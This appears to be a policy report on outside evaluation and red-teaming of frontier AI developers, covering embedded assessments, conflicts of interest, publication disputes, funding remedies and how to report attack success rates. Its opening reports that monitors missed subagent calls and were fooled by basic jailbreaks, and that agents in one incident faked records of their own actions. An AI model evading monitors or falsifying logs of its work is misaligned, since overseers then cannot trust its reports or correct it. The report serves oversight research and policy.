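METR's March 2026 work at Anthropic took one person three weeks. Besides the mislabelled traffic, the evaluator found that the monitors missed every call to subagents, the helper agents that an agent launches. Basic jailbreaks also worked reliably against the monitors, even when the evaluator had given the monitors a warning about the attack. The exercise covered only some of Anthropic's monitoring systems. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's account doesn't mention any check of whether staff review alerts quickly enough to prevent harm.

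At about the same time, METR ran a broader and shallower exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, during a four-week window. They also answered a detailed questionnaire about how they use and monitor AI internally. An evaluator can cover four companies in a month with a questionnaire, but has to trust the companies' answers.

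After the Hugging Face incident, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. They spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to clarify questions and fix limitations in earlier drafts of their report. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. At one minute per entry, the message board alone would have taken one person about ten working years. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits.

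With only the transcripts, more time would not have given the evaluators a complete and accurate account of what the agents did. They could not query the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, they found techniques that agents used to fake the record of their own actions.

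No published study seems to have given similar testers different amounts of time or access and compared what they found. The benefit of repeating an attack, at least, can be calculated. If an attack works with probability *q* on each try, the chance that it works at least once in *n* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in fifty, that chance is 64% after 50 tries, 87% after 100 and 95% after 149. The second fifty tries add much less than the first fifty, so at some point a tester does better to try a different attack. The formula does not account for the time spent thinking of attacks, which is probably most of a skilled tester's time.

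### Two accounts of adequate conditions

Evaluators have proposed a minimum standard for themselves. Transluce's *Governance* page lists AEF-1, a standard and checklist dated 4 December 2025 from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the research lab Transluce founded and chairs. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the operating conditions that Stosz and colleagues set out in it:

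- technical access that at least allows open-ended queries, and ideally includes the model's internals
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results

Conditions such as "enough time" still require the evaluator and developer to agree on a number of days. They are useful mainly because an evaluator can use the checklist to state which conditions a developer failed to meet.

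Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes, and found that computing power often determines how independent an evaluator can be. Evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computers, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran the models itself. An evaluator that doesn't run the models can't easily follow up a surprising result.

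The Frontier Model Forum says its member developers bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", depending on the model, its use, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. Assessors may confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods, test the model independently with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The Forum classes red teaming as independent testing. It suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous level of capability.

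AEF-1 and the Forum differ most on who decides what is adequate. AEF-1 sets a minimum that an evaluation must meet, whatever the developer thinks would be useful. The Forum describes what its members do or have considered, and expressly avoids prescribing a standard. A reviewer who reads a developer's test designs without querying the model fits the Forum's account but falls short of AEF-1. This review might still be valuable, since a flawed test design can undermine every result that follows. It becomes a problem when a developer describes it in the same words as a month of independent attacks.

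They also differ on who controls the methods. Under AEF-1, evaluators should control their own methods, while assessors who confirm a developer's tests work largely within the developer's approach. The Forum acknowledges that even confirming tests can be hard, because repeating one may require a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which assessors often can't get.

Neither approach removes a developer's power to withhold access next time. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this pressure, giving the example of an evaluator who fears not being invited back after a critical report. A checklist completed for that one engagement would still show full access and no interference. A longer contract would help more, because the evaluator could publish a critical report without losing access the following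 month.

### Working inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the access to a developer's systems, staff and documents that employees doing comparable work have. They usually work in the developer's offices. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, and the six days at OpenAI were the second.

Developers promised testers much more access in September 2026, after details of the Hugging Face incident became public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with "ongoing access", desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 18 September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator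 Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that called on every frontier company to do the same. The signatories wanted each company to host several organisations with different expertise, and to let them report where they disagreed with one another or with employees.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing evaluations around safety claims. The developer makes a claim, such as that its training did not reward a model for undermining human control, and the evaluators try to disprove it. They might check a random sample of training tasks for any that reward cheating, test checkpoints for signs of cheating, and ask engineers which tasks they distrust. If the engineers' answers conflict with the training records, the evaluators can ask for more evidence. An evaluator with only API access would have to trust the developer's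 description of its training.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay at the developer continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter, because developers change their internal systems so often that findings soon go out of date. The US nuclear regulator already stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Developers may time invitations for when they expect good results, and they can prepare for visits on a fixed schedule. However, few organisations have enough qualified people for a permanent presence, and evaluators may grow too close to the developer's staff, whom they see every day. To limit the second risk, the evaluation organisation could have its off-site staff review the findings.

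The first standing arrangements are only weeks old. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio also work with Anthropic as evaluators. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors followed a month later. The table gives the terms that the companies, the evaluators and press reports have described.

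| Evaluator and host | People and time | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved in advance |
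| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two intended assessments | Checkpoints, outputs and monitoring records from one large training run | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |

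EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the size of METR's team and Anthropic's right to redact. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

OpenAI's first phase doesn't live up to Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help outside researchers find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees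 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz likewise concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI started it voluntarily. He adds that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord requires much less than the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. The terms of that assessment will show whether the pilot's narrow access was a first step or OpenAI is backing away from its pledge.

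Anthropic's arrangement appears closer to what its chief executive promised, at least for METR. In November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close companies are to automating that work. But access alone doesn't guarantee useful findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

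### Why developers limit access, and possible remedies

Security is the most serious reason to limit evaluators' access. Remote evaluators need passwords or digital keys that work over the internet, and an attacker who steals these could copy a model's weights, remove its safety controls or plant a hidden weakness. This risk is a reason to change how evaluators get access, but a weak reason to refuse it. They can work in the developer's building on its devices, with software recording what they open. Banks already do something similar for the European Central Bank's inspectors, who work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not alter them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among its protocols.

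Being on site makes trade secrets harder to protect, because evaluators overhear conversations and see screens unrelated to their work. Anthropic considers some information about computing power and training too commercially sensitive to publish, and plans for evaluators to study it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Developers can seat evaluators away from unrelated teams and show them only samples of training data, which is mainly sensitive in bulk. They can also require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under such strict rules may be a smaller risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

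Release schedules also constrain testing. A test that starts a few days before launch can delay the product or finish too late to change it, and the developer's engineers have to set up accounts and answer questions when they are busiest. Evaluators can avoid much of this by testing checkpoints while training continues. As a first step, they could give their tests to the developer to run on its own checkpoints. This saves time and protects secrets, but the evaluators then depend on the developer to run the tests properly.

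Developers may also fear what evaluators will find. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report, and an AI developer could face a similar order. Non-disclosure agreements and advance review of reports reduce the risk of accidental leaks. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear the remaining risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass its host would give outsiders little assurance. They also acknowledge that as long as assessments are voluntary, companies that take part take on risks that others avoid.

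For disputed requests, they propose that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain to them. Transluce's agreement is weaker, because OpenAI decides on each request without having to meet that standard. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can't use this procedure to force OpenAI to give it access, but readers will at least learn which questions it couldn't pursue. The published record should also include dates, because access granted in the fifth week of a six-week pilot is of little use.

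## Who chooses and pays the testers

A retailer that hires a firm to attack its own customer-service assistant has good reason to want honest results, because it pays for any false refunds. The conflict of interest is much greater when the results are for someone else. A developer that has to satisfy a regulator, an insurer or its customers gains from a clean report whether or not its system is safe, and it usually hires the tester itself. Kalkar and colleagues write that developers of frontier models largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

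### How a client can influence the results

Choosing the tester gives a client a lot of influence, especially if it can choose more than once. In the earlier example of strong and weak testers, half of all systems have a serious flaw, and a clean report from a strong tester leaves a 9% chance that one remains. Suppose a developer quietly hires three strong testers, who miss flaws independently of one another, and shows outsiders only a clean report. A flawed system will get past at least one of the three 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), so the chance of a flaw despite the clean report rises to 21%. With three weak testers it rises to 49%, almost the same as the 50% chance with no report at all.

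A client can also get a clean report from an honest and capable tester by narrowing the scope of the test. If the company that built the retailer's assistant commissions the test and leaves out the refund tool, the testers will not find that tool's flaws. A narrow scope can weaken even a compulsory audit. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

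Testers' judgment can also be swayed by the fee and the hope of another one. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that many assessors are small organisations, which makes them vulnerable to dependence on a single AI company. An assessor may also own shares in the company, receive a bonus tied to its performance, or hope to work there later. As a warning, they cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its books and earning millions from it in consulting fees. Evaluators who take no fee have a similar problem, because they still depend on the developer for future access.

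Control over publication can cancel the benefit of good testing. If a strong tester's public report leaves out half of the serious flaws the tester found, and the developer hasn't fixed them, the chance that a serious flaw remains after a clean report rises from 9% to 35%. That is close to the 41% for a weak tester who reports everything.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture combines several of these problems. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group with a practice built around its Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Nine months later, Anthropic chose Accenture to evaluate those models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will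 lead the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will directly fund Accenture's evaluation work, and that no other customer has a larger deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic therefore chose and pays the evaluator, which makes money by helping other businesses use the product it evaluates.

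Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. In its announcement, it acknowledged that independent evaluation had no settled funding system and that there was no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. According to Stanciuc, it also said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but neither exists yet. In Accenture's favour, Anthropic cited the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI. It added that evaluators make Anthropic's accountability easier to verify without reducing it.

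In October, Anthropic said independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well be financially independent of Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, also well under 1% of the firm's revenue. The partners who handled the Enron account had much more to lose than the firm as a whole, and the same may be true of the people at Accenture who sell Claude.

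None of this shows that Accenture will soften a finding. Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio, so it could check for softened findings by asking two evaluators to test the same safeguard separately and letting both publish their results.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised assessors "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

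According to these people, the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the two sides had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both measures would protect secrets, but engineers are likely to be less frank about a safety problem when a colleague is watching. A ban on working for two companies would also make each evaluator more dependent on the one company hosting them. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR could no longer assess both Anthropic and OpenAI.

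A more basic difficulty is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy it, but they could also show that the training rewarded the model for cheating. Someone with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

Reuters reported that the talks were changing quickly. Two days after its story appeared, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. However, Anthropic can require METR to make some redactions, and OpenAI bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. Both arrangements still fall short of what the companies promised, though removing a trade secret is less serious than rewriting a conclusion.

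METR has responded to the problem by publishing details of how it conducts its reviews. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, each with an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines covered in the update, and promised a further review if the revisions affected its opinions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also tries to mark each place where a conclusion draws on evidence that the public cannot see, so that readers can tell which conclusions they can't fully check.

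### Shared staff, funders and views

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still be close to them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, looked at the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and found the same names recurring on their boards and staff pages. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, and the chief executive of Guidelight, another Forum member, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Bak-Coleman traces much of the network's funding to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has donated heavily to AI safety. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to the movement.

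People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to its AEF-1 standard, but in his reading, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard is lenient about family, friends and colleagues. It also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His example is an invented founder of an AI company who gives his shares to his sister, leaves and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father, who invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

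Some of these connections are hard to avoid because few people know how a frontier model works in detail, and many of them learned it at a developer. Shared funders and views can also bias a finding in either direction. An evaluator with friends at a company might give it the benefit of the doubt, while one who believes AI could cause a catastrophe might read too much into an ambiguous result. Critics have views too. Bak-Coleman, for example, dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks. Kalkar and colleagues warn that industry and ideology could both capture independent evaluation. Hiring evaluators with different funders and expectations would help, because a developer could not then attribute a shared finding to one group's outlook.

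### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether independence changes what auditors report comes from industrial pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year randomised trial they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. The state required highly polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the regulator already certified the auditors and limited how many years in a row one could audit the same plant.

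The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new set of rules and left 240 under the old one. The new rules changed four things:

- A random draw decided which auditor went to which plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff took a random sample of the readings again, without knowing what the auditor had reported.
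- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these rechecks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the tiny solids in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and estimated the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors wanted to pass their clients without drawing attention.

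Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules. They evidently already knew how to measure smoke, so the improvement came mainly from better incentives. Emissions at the plants under the new rules then fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules, mostly because the worst polluters, who had the most to fear from the regulator, cut back. Gujarat's regulator later made random assignment part of its audit scheme.

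The trial is strong evidence that certification and rotation are not enough while the client still picks and pays. It can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced three of them together and the fourth a year later.

### How far the results apply to AI

AI testing shares the features that caused trouble in the old Gujarat audit system. The client picks the tester, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the tester again, and the people who rely on the report can't easily check it. But nobody has run a comparable check on AI testers, so how often they hide or soften findings is unknown. They could do so much less often than the auditors in Gujarat, where audits had become largely a formality.

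A recheck also proves less in AI testing than in emissions testing. An emissions recheck produces a number to compare with a legal limit, but two competent red teams can attack the same system and find different flaws. Suppose an accreditor has a second tester repeat a random 20% of a firm's engagements, and the firm has hidden one serious flaw in each of ten engagements. If the second tester finds 90% of flaws, it has an 86% chance of finding at least one that the firm hid. If it finds only 30%, the chance is 46%. Even if it finds one, the accreditor cannot be sure whether the firm hid the flaw or missed it. Comparing the firm's test logs with its report would cost less and would often answer that question, since the firm would struggle to explain why a successful attack in the logs was missing from the report.

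The fourth change, paying testers for accuracy, requires known answers to check their reports against, which planted flaws could provide. If an accreditor paid for each flaw reported, it would encourage false alarms.

Random assignment works best when there are many clients and many auditors who can do the same job. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and a few organisations able to test their systems. Those organisations have different specialities, so a simple draw could send experts in biological risk to examine a payment system. A draw among the firms qualified for each task would avoid this, but with only two or three candidates it would add little. The market for testing ordinary products, such as the retailer's assistant, has many more firms and clients, so the Gujarat design suits it better.

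The reduction in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce in AI testing. The worst polluters cut their emissions because an honest report could lead the regulator to punish them or close them down. Most AI testing is voluntary, and a developer that receives a bad report can often release the model anyway. More truthful reports would probably make systems safer only where a regulator, an insurer or a large customer acts on them.

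### Remedies and their costs

Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed plan for AI, which they call "frontier AI auditing". Outside experts with secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. These auditors would choose their own measures instead of just confirming tests that the company picked. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

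The plan grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 matches the best of current practice, where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, which the plan recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A graded report would at least stop a developer from presenting a level 1 audit as a definitive assessment of its safety.

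To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships. They also want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which could gain work if developers adopted the plan.

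Disclosure is the cheapest of these measures. To be useful, it would have to cover what Bak-Coleman found missing from AEF-1, including pending job offers and donors' investments. A small non-profit may have trouble finding out what its donors own. Disclosure also leaves the conflict of interest in place, so readers have to guess how much to discount the findings.

Waiting periods remove some conflicts of interest but take skilled people out of a field that is short of them. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave an AI company often can't sell their shares for some time, which makes conflicts harder to avoid. Keeping these people off audits of their old employer is an obvious but partial precaution, because someone who owns shares in one developer also stands to gain from bad news about its rivals.

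Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund instead of paying assessors directly. The fund would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies when they wrote. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would require assessors to have a track record in red teaming and good internal security, and would rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

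Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, at least four times the top of that range, though it pays for building capacity as well as for evaluations. A fund on the proposed scale might therefore be too small to replace what developers now spend. If contributors could threaten to leave, the fund would also move the conflict of interest rather than remove it. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money, so the rules on who governs the fund would matter a great deal.

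The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) gives a similar role to a new federal body. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits and finance the system with fees from companies that opt in. The voluntary fee makes the plan easier to pass, but the developers who most need an outside auditor may be the least willing to join. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could draw these developers in by requiring frontier AI audits when buying AI systems.

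| | Gujarat trial | Pooled fund | Clearinghouse | Frontier AI auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Duflo and colleagues | Koivula and Tlaie | Federation of American Scientists | Brundage and colleagues |
| Who picks the auditor | A random draw | The fund | The clearinghouse | Not fixed, but standard terms would limit shopping around |
| Who pays | A central pool | Mainly developers, through the fund | Developers that opt in | Not fixed, but they want alternatives to payment by the audited company |
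| Who checks the auditor | Technical staff who repeat some readings | The fund sets entry rules, with formal accreditation later | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | A non-profit "auditor of auditors" whose standards the government approves |

The Gujarat design is the only one of the four that has been tested in a trial, and the only one that includes routine remeasurement of the auditors' work. The "auditor of auditors" comes closest to that, since it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and Brundage and colleagues model it on the board that the United States created after Enron to oversee company auditors. They also recommend that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. Rechecks by a second tester would be expensive for frontier models, because each engagement can take weeks and the second team needs the same access as the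 first. For a product like the retailer's assistant, repeating one engagement in five would add about 20% to the total cost of testing, plus the cost of setting up the rechecks.

### The case for a close relationship

Developers and some evaluators can reasonably argue that keeping testers at a distance from developers also has drawbacks. An emissions auditor needs little more than access to the roof, while an AI evaluator may need weeks of help from engineers to understand what to test. METR found the mislabelled traffic at Anthropic only because it worked inside the company, with Anthropic's consent. A developer is likely to give this kind of access more readily to people it has chosen and worked with before, and to fix a flaw sooner when it trusts the person who reports it.

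History offers some support for this view. Koivula and Tlaie trace Germany's TÜV inspection bodies to an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. The boiler owners paid for the inspections and had a strong interest in good ones because their own premises were at risk. The example fits AI best when the developer itself bears the damage, as when its models are stolen. When a flaw mainly harms other people, the developer has less reason to pay for a tester who finds it.

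If the evaluator changed every year, each new one would also have to learn the developer's systems, which could use up much of a short engagement. But a close working relationship doesn't require the developer to set the fee or approve the report. A pooled fund could pay one team to stay at a developer for two or three years, long enough to learn the systems, and then replace it. The developer could still challenge factual errors but could not end the contract over a finding it disliked. It would also lose the freedom to choose people it trusts. A reasonable compromise might be to let the developer object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a tie to a competitor, and have the fund decide.

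### Government testers

Government institutes don't compete for a developer's next contract, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But they answer to politicians, who may want to protect a national industry or avoid embarrassing news. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department. Its US counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

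In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from 8 November, two former officials describe a new and informal arrangement in which CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre.

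These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and they differ on how formal the change is. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press (AP). Critics told the AP they feared the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials would alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

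The centre is weak in other ways too. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. The director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now runs the centre as well. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. None of this proves that anyone has changed a finding, but without the reports, outsiders would have no way to notice if someone did.

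OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. More money would let it test more models but would not make it more independent while the White House controls its budget. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to act as neutral technical overseers, and cites this as a reason to have accredited private auditors do the testing. But its proposed clearinghouse would be under direct government oversight, so an administration that wanted gentler audits could try to influence which firms it accredits and where it sends them. Assigning auditors by a public random draw would make it much harder to influence where they are sent.

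## What testers and developers disclose about their methods

Suppose a retailer hires two firms to attack its customer-service assistant, and each reports an attack success rate of 2%. The first firm means that 2% of its attempts succeeded, and the second means that it got the assistant to take 2% of the forbidden actions it tested. The retailer would need to make different repairs in each case, but it can't tell the two results apart unless the firms explain what they counted.

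### What a reader needs to know

A reader needs at least the eleven items below to judge a red-team result. The entries come from an invented report on the retailer's assistant.

| Item | Example entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Build of 3 November, with the refund tool connected | A later update can repair a flaw or create one |
| Threat assumed | A dishonest customer without technical training | A professional criminal might succeed where this customer fails |
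| Testers | Four people, two of them experienced in attacking language models | Beginners miss flaws that experts find |
| Hours | 120 hours of attacks | A short test mostly finds obvious flaws |
| Access | A customer account, the system instructions and the logs | Testers can't find flaws beyond their reach |
| Attempts | 100 tries at each of 20 forbidden actions | A rate from ten tries is little better than a guess |
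| Scoring rule | Success when the payment system receives a refund order | A looser rule would raise the rate |
| Baseline | 6% for the previous version, under the same attacks | Without it, nobody knows whether 2% is an improvement |
| Failed attacks | 1,960 attempts, grouped by method | They show which defences held |
| Exclusions | The payment company's own software, and every language except English | Flaws may remain there |
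| Conflicts of interest | The assistant's developer paid for the test | The firm may want to please it |

When a test finds no problems, the failed attacks are most of the useful information in the report. They are easy to leave out because they give the client nothing to fix. If a firm testing a retailer's AI system lists 300 attempts on the refund tool and none on the order database, the retailer knows that the next tester should try the database.

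The right baseline depends on the risk. It could be the previous version for the assistant, but for a model that might help someone build a weapon, it is what that person could do with a search engine and some textbooks. A model that repeats information from a library book adds much less danger than one that saves a novice months of work.

Exclusions also limit where a result applies. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a stated scope, which specifies the model version, its connections to other software, its permitted uses and anything the evaluators left out. A finding about one version would need a new review after an update, and a finding about one company's use of a model wouldn't automatically apply to another's. Under this rule, a developer could not advertise a whole family of models as "independently red-teamed" just because a firm had once tested one of them.

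### Three systems with the same success rate

An attack that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts, or one in fifty, has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. A reader who takes "2%" to mean "almost safe" would therefore be badly wrong about a patient attacker. But the reader would also be wrong to assume that every 2% implies 87%. In the invented report, the testers made 2,000 attempts and succeeded 40 times. At least three kinds of system could produce that result:

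| How the successes arise | Success rate per attempt | Forbidden actions an attacker would achieve with 100 tries at each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action works 2% of the time | 2% | About 17 of 20 |
| Two actions work 20% of the time, the others never | 2% | 2 of 20 |
| One action works 40% of the time, the others never | 2% | 1 of 20 |

The first system has a general weakness that a new filter for one request won't fix, while the third has one serious flaw that the retailer's engineers could probably repair in a week. To tell which system they have, the engineers need the number of attempts and successes for each action, which would add one table to the firm's report.

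The 87% figure also holds only if the attacker can keep trying. If the assistant locks an account after ten failed attempts, the chance of success per account falls to about 18%, and the attacker needs ten accounts to get back to 87%. Testers should report whether anything slowed them down. Asking the retailer to switch off account locking is a sensible way to save time, but a firm that does this should disclose it next to the rate.

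Chance also makes results from a small number of attempts imprecise. If a firm makes 100 attempts at an action and succeeds twice, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 7%. An attacker with 100 tries would then have between a 42% and a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once, a range too wide to be of much use. With 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, that range narrows to between 73% and 96%. Nor does a result of no successes in 100 attempts mean that the rate is 0%, since an attack that works 3% of the time would produce that result about one time in 20.

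*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends such intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

Simple intervals can still be too narrow when the attempts fall into groups. In the third system above, all 40 successes came from one action, and a different list of 20 actions might have included none like it, or three. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method for grouped data, on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A red-team firm doesn't need such a complex method for the retailer, but it should not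 treat 2,000 attempts at 20 actions as 2,000 different tests.

### Reporting standards

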